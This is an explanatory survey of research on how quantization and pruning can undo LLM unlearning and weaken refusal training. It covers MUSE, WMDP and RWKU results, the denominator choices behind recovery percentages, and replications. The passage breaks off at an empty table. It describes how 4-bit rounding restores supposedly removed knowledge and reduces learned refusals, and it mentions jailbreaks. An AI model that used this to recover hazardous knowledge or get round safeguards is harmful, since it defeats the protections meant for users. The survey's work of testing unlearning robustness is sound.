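# How quantization and pruning change unlearning and refusal in language models

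## What compression, unlearning and refusal training do to a model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that the program multiplies with its input. Developers usually train and test a model in full precision, with 16 or 32 bits for each weight, but many users run a compressed copy. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, pruning removes weights or whole parts of the model, and low-rank compression replaces a large table of weights with a product of smaller ones.

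Developers also alter finished models for legal or safety reasons. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove the influence of certain data, such as a copyrighted book. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Both change the weights that compression later rounds or deletes, and the changes can be small enough for compression to disturb them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits can bring back much of the information that unlearning seemed to have removed.

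### Compression

People compress models mainly to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 3.5 at 4 bits, so it can run on an ordinary graphics card instead of a costly one. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) cut models with 175 billion weights from 16 bits per weight (350 gigabytes) to 3 or 4. The conversion took about four hours of graphics-processor time, and the result ran on a single graphics processor.

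Storing weights in fewer bits also speeds up generation, because the hardware normally has to read all the weights from memory to produce each token. The small board in *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) can read 19.2 gigabytes a second. A model with a billion weights fills 2 gigabytes at 16 bits, so such a board could produce at most nine or ten tokens a second; at 4 bits the limit rises to about 38. *AWQ* (2023) reports measured speedups of 3.2 to 3.3 times over a common 16-bit implementation on desktop and mobile graphics processors. Quantization also reduces the memory needed for further training. According to *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026), fine-tuning a model of 65 billion weights takes under 48 gigabytes when the base model is frozen in 4-bit form, instead of more than 780.

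Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of levels, at most 256 with 8 bits and 16 with 4 bits. The software usually divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so that one very large weight reduces precision only within its own block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, a plain 4-bit scheme has levels 0.1 apart, and weights of 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3. With 8 bits, the levels are about 0.0055 apart and the two weights stay distinct.

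That plain scheme is called round-to-nearest. It works well at 8 bits but poorly at 4 or fewer, as *LQ-LoRA* (2023) notes, so most newer methods use calibration data, a small set of text passages run through the model, without training it, to measure the signals that normally reach each layer. Calibration shows which rounding errors would most damage the model's output on similar text, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can also differ because they were calibrated on different text.

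GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far. It chooses the adjustments using approximate second-order information, meaning how steeply the layer's error curves as each weight changes. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) is based on the observation that about 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest. It identifies these weights by the size of the activations (the intermediate signals) they multiply, and scales up their channels before rounding to reduce their relative rounding error.

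NF4, the 4-bit format in *QLoRA* (2023), needs no calibration data. It divides each block of 64 weights by the block's largest absolute value and assigns every result to one of 16 fixed levels. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so NF4 places its levels close together near zero and farther apart towards the ends, aiming to give each level about the same number of weights. *QLoRA* calls this information-theoretically optimal. *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (2023) disputes that, because scaled weights cluster more tightly around zero in larger blocks and one fixed set of levels can't suit every block size. The dispute matters little here, but it shows that "4-bit" doesn't name a single procedure. "8-bit" doesn't either. For example, the 8-bit mode of bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library, keeps a few columns with unusually large values at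 16 bits (*Towards Green AI*, 2026).

All of these are forms of post-training quantization, which converts a finished model without retraining it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so the model can adapt to it.

Pruning removes weights or whole layers. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. This can remove the more important weight, because a small weight may multiply a large input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 20 contributes 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 contributes only 0.5. Wanda, a later method, instead ranks weights by the product of weight size and input size, using calibration data to measure the inputs. SparseGPT also uses calibration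 data, and it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ does. For both methods the user sets the sparsity, which is the share of weights that become zero. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested values from 25% to 75%. Scattered zeros save memory only if the storage format or the hardware can exploit them. Layer removal is cruder but saves memory directly. It deletes entire layers, usually ones whose output differs little from their input, and passes the signal straight to the next layer.

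The usual form of low-rank compression is truncated singular value decomposition. It breaks a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, then keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, but its 512 strongest patterns fit into two thin matrices with about 4.2 million weights in total. Truncation removes anything the model stored only in the weak patterns, whereas rounding changes every weight a little.

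### Approximate unlearning

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it without that data. This is too expensive for language models, so researchers use approximate unlearning instead. They start with the target model, which was trained on all the data, and train it a little further until it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, the data to be removed. They also try to preserve its performance on the retain set, the data it should keep. When they can afford to, they compare the result with a model retrained without the forget set.

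Most methods express the two wishes as two losses, quantities that training tries to make small. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_f,y_f)\in D_{\text{forget}}}\big[L_{\text{forget}}(y_f\mid x_f;\theta)\big]+\alpha\cdot\mathbb{E}_{(x_r,y_r)\in D_{\text{retain}}}\big[L_{\text{retain}}(y_r\mid x_r;\theta)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the text that follows it, and 𝔼 is an average over the data set. The forget loss is high while the model can still reproduce the forget set, and the retain loss is high when the model does badly on everything else. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss, so a large α preserves more of the model's general usefulness but makes it forget less.

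Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. It reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the correct next token on the forget set. Training can keep reducing this loss indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) showed on a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still moves the weights by a roughly constant amount at each step. In a language model, gradient ascent caused what the paper calls catastrophic collapse, in which general performance quickly drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

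Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, compares the current model π_θ with the model before unlearning, π_ref:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The loss can't fall below zero. If *r* is the ratio in the inner brackets, NPO takes the same steps as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1+*r*^β). At the start of training *r* is 1, so this factor is also 1 and the two methods take the same step. As an answer becomes less likely, the factor shrinks and NPO almost stops lowering the answer's probability. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 0.00002 once every token in a 50-token answer is a tenth as probable as it was. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for any *r*, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

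Neither method protects the retain set by itself, so researchers add one of two regularizers as the retain loss. One is gradient descent on the retain set, which is ordinary training on the data to keep and rewards correct predictions. The other penalizes differences between the unlearned model's next-token predictions and the target model's on the retain set, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). This keeps the model close to its former behaviour on that data, including its mistakes.

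Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) defines its loss on a model's activations rather than its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and a fixed random direction **u**. For each token of hazardous text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the layer's activations and *c***u**, where *c* is a chosen constant. For harmless text, the retain loss is the squared distance between the layer's activations and those of the original model. After training, hazardous text produces large, meaningless activations that the later layers can't process. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, so most of the network's weights don't change.

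### Four benchmarks

Judging whether unlearning worked requires a comparison, and the four standard benchmarks differ considerably in the comparisons they allow. In two of them, researchers fine-tune a model on material it can't have seen before, then try to make it unlearn that material. Because they add the material themselves, they can also build the retrained model, which is trained without it, for comparison.

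*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The main score, forget quality, is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, adjusted for length. If a model gives "romance" one tenth the probability of "historical fiction" for an author who wrote historical fiction, the ratio is 0.1 and the fact is still in the model. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in a model never trained on the forget set. A high value means the test shows no significant difference between the two. Even with only two authors to forget, none of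 the four methods the paper tested reached the customary threshold of 0.05.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text. The forget set is either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is, respectively, other news articles or a fan encyclopedia about the novels. Verbatim memorization measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the forget set matches the original. Knowledge memorization measures how well the model answers questions about the forget set's content. Both use ROUGE-L, which scores the word sequences that two texts share, here from 0 to 100. Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was in the training data, relative to the retrained model. Zero is ideal, strongly negative values mean too little unlearning, and strongly positive values mean too much. Utility is the knowledge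 score on the retain set.

The retrained model doesn't score zero on MUSE. It gets 33.1 on the news questions, against 63.9 for the target model, and 28.9 on the Harry Potter questions, against 59.4. Plausible guesses share words with the right answer, and a model trained on the fan encyclopedia can still answer some questions about Hogwarts. A score of zero is therefore a warning sign, and gradient ascent alone scored zero on both the news forget set and the retain set. Adding the KL regularizer brought the retain score back up to 44.8 but left the forget score at 50.2, well above the retrained model's 33.1.

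WMDP and RWKU target knowledge that models picked up in their original training, which nobody is going to repeat just to produce a retrained model. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 3,668 questions in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. They cover topics that lead up to or are close to dangerous knowledge, but leave out the most sensitive material. The score is accuracy, and guessing among the four options gives 25%. Li and colleagues used RMU to lower Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model also lost knowledge of introductory virology.

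*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that names 200 famous people for a model to forget and supplies no forget set or retain set for training. A model that has to forget Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film. The benchmark's 13,131 probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial questions, such as ones that use role play or another language. Lower ROUGE-L scores mean more forgetting, and the only natural baseline is the model before unlearning.

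### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and often also on pairs of replies in which a rater preferred the refusal. This changes how the model responds to harmful requests, but it doesn't try to remove the knowledge of chemistry or code that a harmful answer would use.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that end in a harmful answer, and researchers often measure it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Both rates can be low, because a badly compressed model may reply with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The rates also depend on how the replies are graded. Searching for stock phrases of apology takes little compute, but it misses refusals in unusual words and counts a reply that apologizes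 and then complies as a refusal. Using a second language model as the judge catches more of these cases but adds that model's own errors.

Over-refusal is declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. A model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but is useless, so a change in refusals after compression is hard to interpret without also testing the model on harmless requests.

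### Missing knowledge and withheld knowledge

A model may fail to answer a question because its weights lack the knowledge or because it withholds knowledge they contain. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge and refusal training to make the model withhold it, but the methods can overlap. One of the TOFU baselines trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer". Maini and colleagues, who introduced TOFU, ask how to tell whether the information is gone when a model abstains.

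Jin and colleagues tried the same idea, which they call rejection tuning, on RWKU with Llama 3 8B. The score on direct questions dropped from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people dropped only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to refuse questions, and the fill-in-the-blank sentences didn't resemble questions closely enough to trigger a refusal. Gradient ascent on the same model lowered both scores, to 31.6 on the questions and 39.1 on the blanks, though a drop in both doesn't prove erasure either. A method that only prompts the model to act as if it had forgotten, without changing any weights, produced the lowest direct-question score in the comparison, 1.9, and cut the fill-in-the-blank score to 26.2.

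Other tests measure knowledge that a model's written answers may not reveal. WMDP is scored by which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal doesn't prevent a question from being scored. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's internal activations, and found that on RMU models they did only slightly better than guessing. This is decent evidence of removal, but tests of this kind can't quite show that knowledge is absent, because it could remain in a form that the probe can't detect.

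Compression is therefore an informative test of unlearning. Rounding a weight adds no information about the Harry Potter novels. If a 4-bit copy correctly answers questions about them that the full-precision unlearned model got wrong, and scores well above a model retrained without the novels, the unlearned weights must still have contained the knowledge in some form. A lower refusal rate after compression does not imply that knowledge was hidden, because refusal training does not try to remove any.

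## The first experiments on quantizing unlearned models

Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding can undo unlearning. They first published the finding in October 2024, as *Does your LLM truly unlearn?*, and presented it under the paper's present title at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They report in their abstract that models unlearned with a utility constraint, meaning a retain loss that protects the model's other abilities, kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

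Zhang and colleagues were concerned that a company might remove a copyrighted book from an open model at the owner's request, and that users would then bring the book back just by shrinking the model to fit their hardware. They weren't looking for a way to attack unlearned models. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had combined unlearning with compression a few months earlier and reached different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier work neglecting utility.

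### Six methods at three precisions

The main experiments use the two MUSE corpora and the models that Lee and colleagues released with them. The news models start from Llama 2 7B, which was released before the BBC articles in the corpus were published. The forget set has 0.8 million tokens of articles and the retain set has 1.6 million. The Harry Potter models start from ICLM-7B, whose original training data didn't include the novels. Their forget set has 1.1 million tokens of the novels, and their retain set has 0.5 million tokens of the fan encyclopedia.

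Zhang and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to each target model. Two were gradient ascent and NPO with no regularizer to protect the retain set. The other four combined gradient ascent or NPO with a regularizer, either ordinary training on the retain set or the KL penalty. Unlearning ran for ten passes over the news data and five over the Harry Potter data. On the news data, the retain loss had a weight of 1 in all four regularized methods. On the Harry Potter data, its weight was 2 for the two KL methods, and 100 and 300 for the two that trained on the retain set.

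They then used round-to-nearest to quantize each model to 8 bits and to 4 bits, and scored every copy on the usual MUSE measures. They skipped 2 bits because rounding that coarsely damages a model's general performance too much. The table gives the verbatim and knowledge memorization scores on the forget set, each in the order full precision, 8 bits, 4 bits.

| Model | News, verbatim | News, knowledge | Books, verbatim | Books, knowledge |
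|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58.4 / 40.8 / 34.2 | 63.9 / 66.4 / 54.4 | 99.8 / 99.0 / 85.3 | 59.4 / 45.1 / 36.8 |
| Retrained (no 8-bit test) | 20.8 / – / 18.5 | 33.1 / – / 36.0 | 14.3 / – / 13.6 | 28.9 / – / 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 / 0.0 / 25.0 | 28.9 / 26.9 / 50.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 17.9 | 2.9 / 3.7 / 33.7 |
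| Gradient ascent + KL | 14.1 / 15.3 / 33.8 | 27.1 / 29.0 / 50.9 | 13.0 / 12.4 / 75.6 | 15.1 / 10.1 / 34.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 / 16.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 25.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 7.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 5.3 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.3 / 0.1 / 33.2 | 46.1 / 44.2 / 51.4 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 66.0 | 13.4 / 14.0 / 31.9 |
| NPO + KL | 16.6 / 17.0 / 34.1 | 36.6 / 37.2 / 53.7 | 12.4 / 11.7 / 70.9 | 13.7 / 11.2 / 34.2 |

All 16 forget scores for the four constrained methods rose after quantization to 4 bits. NPO with retain training had both the smallest and the largest rise. Its knowledge score on the news rose by 5.3 points, while its verbatim score on the novels rose from 0.4 to 66.0, meaning that the model went from reproducing almost nothing of Harry Potter to reproducing a great deal of it.

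There was little or no recovery at 8 bits. None of the 16 scores rose by more than 2 points, and several fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the coarser levels at 4 bits, which often cause an original weight and its slightly altered unlearned version to round to the same value.

Quantization also reversed the damage that unlearning had done to performance on the retain set. It normally lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, and the retrained news model lost 8.5 points on the retain set at 4 bits. But the average score of the four constrained news models rose from 32.3 to 47.6, close to the quantized target's 48.2. At full precision, two of the four had overshot the ideal privacy leakage of zero, scoring 87.1 and 107.2. After quantization, all four scored between −99.1 and −99.8, compared with −99.8 for the target. By these measures, the four quantized models were very hard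 to distinguish from a quantized model that had never gone through unlearning.

The novels are a partial exception. After quantization, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training recovered most of its ability to answer questions about Harry Potter (33.7, against 36.8 for the quantized target) but little of the wording, with a verbatim score of 17.9, only about 4 points above the quantized retrained model's. Quantization can therefore restore knowledge of the facts without restoring much of the text, and a single average hides this difference.

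### What the controls rule out

Rounding alone doesn't create the missing knowledge. The retrained model tests this, because it went through the same rounding but never saw the forget set. If rounding raised these scores by itself, for instance by making a model's answers vaguer and so more likely to share words with the right ones, the retrained model's scores should have risen too. Most of them fell. Its verbatim score went from 14.3 to 13.6 on the novels and from 20.8 to 18.5 on the news, and its knowledge score on the novels also dropped. Only its knowledge score on the news rose, by 2.9 points, while the constrained methods gained an average of 16.9 points on the same questions.

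The quantized target serves as a control. If 4-bit rounding only removes what unlearning added, no unlearned model should show more knowledge of the forget set after rounding than the quantized target does. None did on any of the four measures, though NPO with the KL penalty came within 0.1 points of the target on the news text.

After unconstrained gradient ascent, the model scored zero at every precision on tests of whether it remembered the novels. Zhang and colleagues call this apparent success misleading, because the model also scored zero on the retain set, before and after rounding. It couldn't reveal the novels because it had lost the ability to answer anything.

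NPO without a constraint also scored zero on everything at full precision, including the retain set. After 4-bit rounding, it scored 27.9 on the news retain set and 25.4 on the news forget set. So quantization can still restore some of what a model lost, even if the model scores zero at full precision. NPO probably moved the weights less than gradient ascent did, because its steps shrink, but the scores alone don't establish this. The headline average reasonably leaves out both unconstrained methods, since nobody would release either model.

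### How the denominator changes the result

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues use gradient ascent plus the KL penalty on the novels as an example, and put the model's retained knowledge at 13% in full precision and about 89% after quantization. These percentages have different denominators. The underlying verbatim scores are 13.0 and 75.6. Dividing 13.0 by the target's score of 99.8 gives 13%, but dividing 75.6 by 99.8 gives 76%. Getting 89% requires dividing by 85.3, the target's score after its own 4-bit rounding.

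The headline figures fit the same pattern. Averaging each column of the table over the four constrained methods and summing the four averages gives 60.2 at full precision and 174.3 at 4 bits. The target's scores sum to 281.5 at full precision and 210.7 at 4 bits, so the methods' totals are 21% and 83% of the target's. If both totals are divided by the target's full-precision total, the rise is from 21% to 62%.

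The right denominator depends on the question. Dividing by the quantized target measures how closely a 4-bit unlearned model resembles a 4-bit model that skipped unlearning, which shows whether unlearning achieved anything for users of the compressed copy. Dividing by the full-precision target is better for a publisher who wants to know how much of a book has become available again, because anything lost to rounding is missing from both 4-bit copies, so comparing them would hide the loss.

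Both versions also count guesses as knowledge. The same calculation gives the retrained model a "retention" of 34% of the forget set at full precision and 44% at 4 bits, although it never saw any of that data. The constrained methods' 21% at full precision is well below the retrained model's 34%, so much of what looks like thorough forgetting is performance worse than that of a model that never saw the material.

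Subtracting the retrained model's score from both the numerator and the denominator corrects this, so that 0% means the model knows no more than the retrained model and 100% means it knows as much as the target. For gradient ascent with KL on the novels, with all three models at 4 bits, this gives (75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6), or 86%. The next table applies the four possible baselines to the same 4-bit scores.

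| Baseline for the 4-bit scores | Gradient ascent + KL, Books verbatim | Four constrained methods, News verbatim | Four constrained methods, all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized target | 89% | 92% | 83% |
| Full-precision target | 76% | 54% | 62% |
| Quantized target, above quantized retrained model | 86% | 83% | 69% |
| Full-precision target, above full-precision retrained model | 72% | 29% | 42% |

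Every row shows substantial recovery, but the amount depends on how it is calculated. The same verbatim scores on the news can give a recovery of 92% or 29%. For the narrower question of whether the unlearned weights still held the knowledge, the third row seems the fairest, because both comparison models have gone through the same rounding and guesses get no credit. In that row, overall recovery is 69%.

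The score on the wording of the Harry Potter novels also makes up 40% of the quantized target's total, because the target reproduces them almost perfectly. A method's result on that wording therefore affects the average more than its result on the news.

The gap between the baselines is widest for the news text because 4-bit rounding cut the target's own verbatim score there by 41% but its retain score by only 13%. *Bits and Memories* (2026) found the same pattern in models of three sizes. Quantization destroyed memorized passages faster than it reduced general capability, and the difference grew with model size, probably because reciting a text word for word depends on finely tuned weights. The Harry Potter target fits this pattern less well, since it lost 15% of its verbatim score and 25% of its retain score. It may have learned the novels so thoroughly that rounding left most of the memorized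 text intact.

The quantized target is also an unreliable baseline because its score varies between experiments. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trained new models with Zhang and colleagues' released code and rounded them to FP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels. Their quantized news target had a verbatim score of 46.8, compared with 34.2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. For NPO with retain training, the 4-bit unlearned model scored 29.1 in the new experiment and 33.2 in the old one. Relative to the quantized target, recovery is 62% in the new experiment and 97% in the old one. Relative to the full-precision target, the results are much closer, at 51% and 57%.

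### GPTQ and AWQ

Round-to-nearest is the crudest form of quantization, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the news experiments with GPTQ and AWQ. These better methods are designed to preserve everything else about a model, so one might expect them to preserve unlearning too.

AWQ and GPTQ preserved unlearning little better than round-to-nearest. The constrained unlearning methods' verbatim scores averaged 30.0 with AWQ and 30.2 with GPTQ, compared with 31.5 for round-to-nearest. The largest difference for any single unlearning method was 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reason is the calibration text, which usually comes from general sources such as Wikipedia and doesn't resemble the forget set. GPTQ and AWQ protect the model's output on the calibration text, and unlearning certain BBC articles hardly changes that output.

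The evidence on GPTQ and AWQ is thinner than the rest. It covers only the news corpus, and it doesn't include a target model quantized with either method, so the unlearned models' scores can't be divided by those of a target model quantized the same way. Yuan and Yuan point out that Zhang and colleagues also didn't report the group size, the number of weights that share one scale. This matters because Yuan and Yuan saw almost no verbatim recovery with either method when 128 weights shared a scale, but strong recovery with GPTQ when a whole channel did.

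### RWKU and RMU

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and rejection tuning on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. The three columns cover fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial questions.

| Method on RWKU | Blanks, full → 4-bit | Questions, full → 4-bit | Adversarial, full → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 → 64.6 | 27.6 → 49.3 | 51.2 → 68.6 |
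| NPO | 46.2 → 48.9 | 36.1 → 42.7 | 31.8 → 44.0 |
| Rejection tuning | 76.6 → 66.6 | 25.7 → 47.3 | 34.2 → 66.9 |

The model before unlearning scored 85.9, 76.4 and 77.7. Eight of the unlearned models' nine scores rose after quantization, but by very different amounts. Quantization restored about half of the points that gradient ascent had removed on blanks and questions, but less than 7 points on either for NPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the one drop, for rejection tuning on the blanks, to the general loss of accuracy from quantization. They note that this model had kept most of the knowledge after unlearning.

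The other two scores for rejection tuning are therefore the most informative in the table. As in the original RWKU tests, the model had mostly learned to decline questions. After quantization it declined far less often, or at least less effectively, and its adversarial score almost doubled. Quantization therefore undid something closer to a refusal than to an erasure. The comparison can't go much further, because there is no quantized copy of the original model to set a ceiling and no retrained model to set a floor.

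Zhang and colleagues tested RMU on the Harry Potter novels. It was a natural candidate for better results because it targets a model's activations and not just its answers. After 4-bit rounding, the verbatim score rose from 14.2 to 50.5 and the knowledge score from 0.0 to 29.3. A version with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations during training to make unlearning harder to reverse, did about as badly, scoring 43.0 and 27.4 after rounding.

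These numbers are weak evidence against RMU, however, because the model was already broken before rounding. It scored 0.0 on the retain set, and its fluency score, which measures how varied its wording is, had dropped from 573.3 to 69.3. Rounding raised the retain score to 41.8 and fluency to 689.5, a similar recovery to that of unconstrained NPO. RMU can produce a working model on this corpus. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports one that scored 60.8 on the retain set with a verbatim score of only 11.1 on the novels.

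### Limits of the experiments

Some of the unlearned models had not forgotten in any useful sense. Gradient ascent with KL cut the news knowledge score from 63.9 to 27.1 and the retain score from 55.2 to 23.1, a 58% drop in both. The model had become worse at news in general, and the rise after rounding is partly a recovery from this damage. Both KL methods also left privacy leakage on the news at −91.6 or below, so an outsider could still tell that the forget set had been in the training data. Lee and colleagues had seen similar problems with the same two methods, though their runs did less harm to the retain set. NPO with retain training removed nearly all of the news wording but kept a knowledge score of 46.1, 13 points above the retrained model, so rounding had less knowledge to restore.

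The full-precision scores are also somewhat uncertain. In a second table, which tests a repair called SURE, Zhang and colleagues list higher ones for three of the constrained methods on the novels. For example, gradient ascent with KL has a full-precision verbatim score of 23.8 instead of 13.0, but the same 4-bit score of 75.6. With these baselines, the 21% in the headline would be 26%. This change is small compared with the recovery, but the tables don't show how much scores vary between runs, so it is hard to say which differences of a few points are meaningful.

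All the memory scores on MUSE and RWKU are ROUGE scores. An average of 33.8 on news passages could reflect a few articles recited in full or scattered phrases from all of them, a difference that would matter a great deal to a copyright owner. ROUGE is also a rough measure of knowledge at best, because it gives no credit for a correct answer in different words and some credit for a wrong answer in similar words.

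The range of models and material is narrow too. The main results come from two 2023 models with 7 billion weights each, and from two bodies of English text that the models had been deliberately trained on shortly before. The RWKU experiments add one model with 8 billion weights and test knowledge from its original training, but their results are less consistent. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that quantization recovers far more knowledge than the jailbreaks, fine-tuning and other attacks that Lynch and colleagues tried on an unlearned model in 2024. None of those attacks raised the model's retained knowledge to 20%. The comparison is loose because the two sets of percentages come from different experiments.

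Others have reproduced the central result with the same code. In Yuan and Yuan's experiments, NPO with retain training again left a verbatim score of 0.0 on the news at full precision, and the score again rose in the FP4 copies, to an average of 29.1 over three training runs. But Yuan and Yuan trace this recovery largely to an unintended feature of the code, which rounds weights to 16 bits after every training step and so discards most of the small changes made by unlearning. When they altered only this rounding step, the FP4 score fell to 0.1.

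## Later tests that found large, small or no recovery

Most later tests found less recovery than Zhang and colleagues did on MUSE, and several found none. This is partly because some of the models had barely forgotten the material, so compression had little to restore. The remaining variation seems to depend on the unlearning method, whether the changes are in the model's own weights or in a separate add-on, and the task used in the test.

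The size of the effect varies even on MUSE. Wang, Deng and colleagues (*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, 2026) agree that quantization weakens forgetting more than it weakens general performance. But *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* describes a method that mostly withstood 4-bit quantization. On the news data, its verbatim score rose by 4.7 points to only 5.8, and its knowledge score rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 33.1. Neither score rose on the Harry Potter novels.

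### Compressing first or unlearning first

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of compression, unlearning and knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model. For unlearning they used gradient ascent, RMU and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus ordinary training on retained data. For compression they used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ. The main model was Llama 3 8B. They measured average accuracy on 3,260 WMDP questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%.

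They ran every pair in both orders and reported two numbers. Order-free error is the error for the better of the two orders. For WMDP this is the remaining accuracy, so lower is better. Order sensitivity is the absolute difference between the two orders.

Gradient difference worked poorly with pruning. At 25% sparsity, its order sensitivity was 0.17 with Wanda and 0.22 with SparseGPT. Unlearning before pruning left accuracies of 35% and 28%, which implies about 52% and 50% for the reverse order. For RMU, the order mattered much less with Wanda (0.03), SparseGPT (0.02) and 4-bit AWQ (0.01), but a lot with 4-bit GPTQ (0.18), where compressing first again gave the worse result.

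The main warning is therefore about unlearning a model that is already compressed, which is a different problem from recovery. It would affect anyone who has only a compressed copy and wants to remove something from it. Most compression formats don't allow further training, so for the "compress first" order Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to decompress the model, unlearn, and then compress it again with the same method. The second compression may be especially likely to prune or round away small changes to weights that were already at zero or on a 4-bit level, and the experiment can't separate this from unlearning that never worked. The warning may also be weaker for other models, since the order of compression and unlearning made little difference on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B.

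The results are reassuring for the usual order, in which a developer unlearns and a user compresses later. When RMU was applied first, accuracy after compression can't have been higher than 28% with AWQ, 32% with Wanda or 30% with SparseGPT. Those scores are close to what guessing would produce.

Zhang and colleagues' objection that this work neglects utility is only partly fair. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, for every combination, and both gradient difference and RMU try to preserve performance on retained data. The objection does apply to one of the best-looking results, gradient difference with AWQ, which cut WMDP accuracy to 24%. Even when unlearning and quantization were applied in the better order, that model's MMLU accuracy was only 42%, compared with 56% for RMU with AWQ, so it had lost much more than hazardous knowledge. Such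 a broad loss does not explain RMU's low WMDP scores after compression.

### Multiple-choice accuracy after NF4

In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran a larger set of WMDP tests to compare other unlearning methods with their own, MANSU. They quantized unlearned models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, to NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, and measured accuracy before and after. The other methods included gradient ascent on all weights or on only three layers, NPO, a version of NPO without a reference model (SimNPO), and SimNPO with updates projected away from directions that matter for retained data.

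The paper gives different figures for the largest effect. The abstract gives up to 5 points of accuracy, and the introduction gives 6 to 7 points for every gradient-based method. The largest gain in the main results table is 13.3 points. An appendix table lists a gain of 23.3 points for gradient ascent on Qwen 3 8B with the cybersecurity questions, but the main table lists 1.7 for the same combination. The starting accuracies also differ (21.3% and 36.0%), so the two entries probably come from different runs.

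The table below shows some typical and extreme results, all in percent.

| Model and topic | Method | Original | Unlearned | After NF4 | MMLU, original → unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
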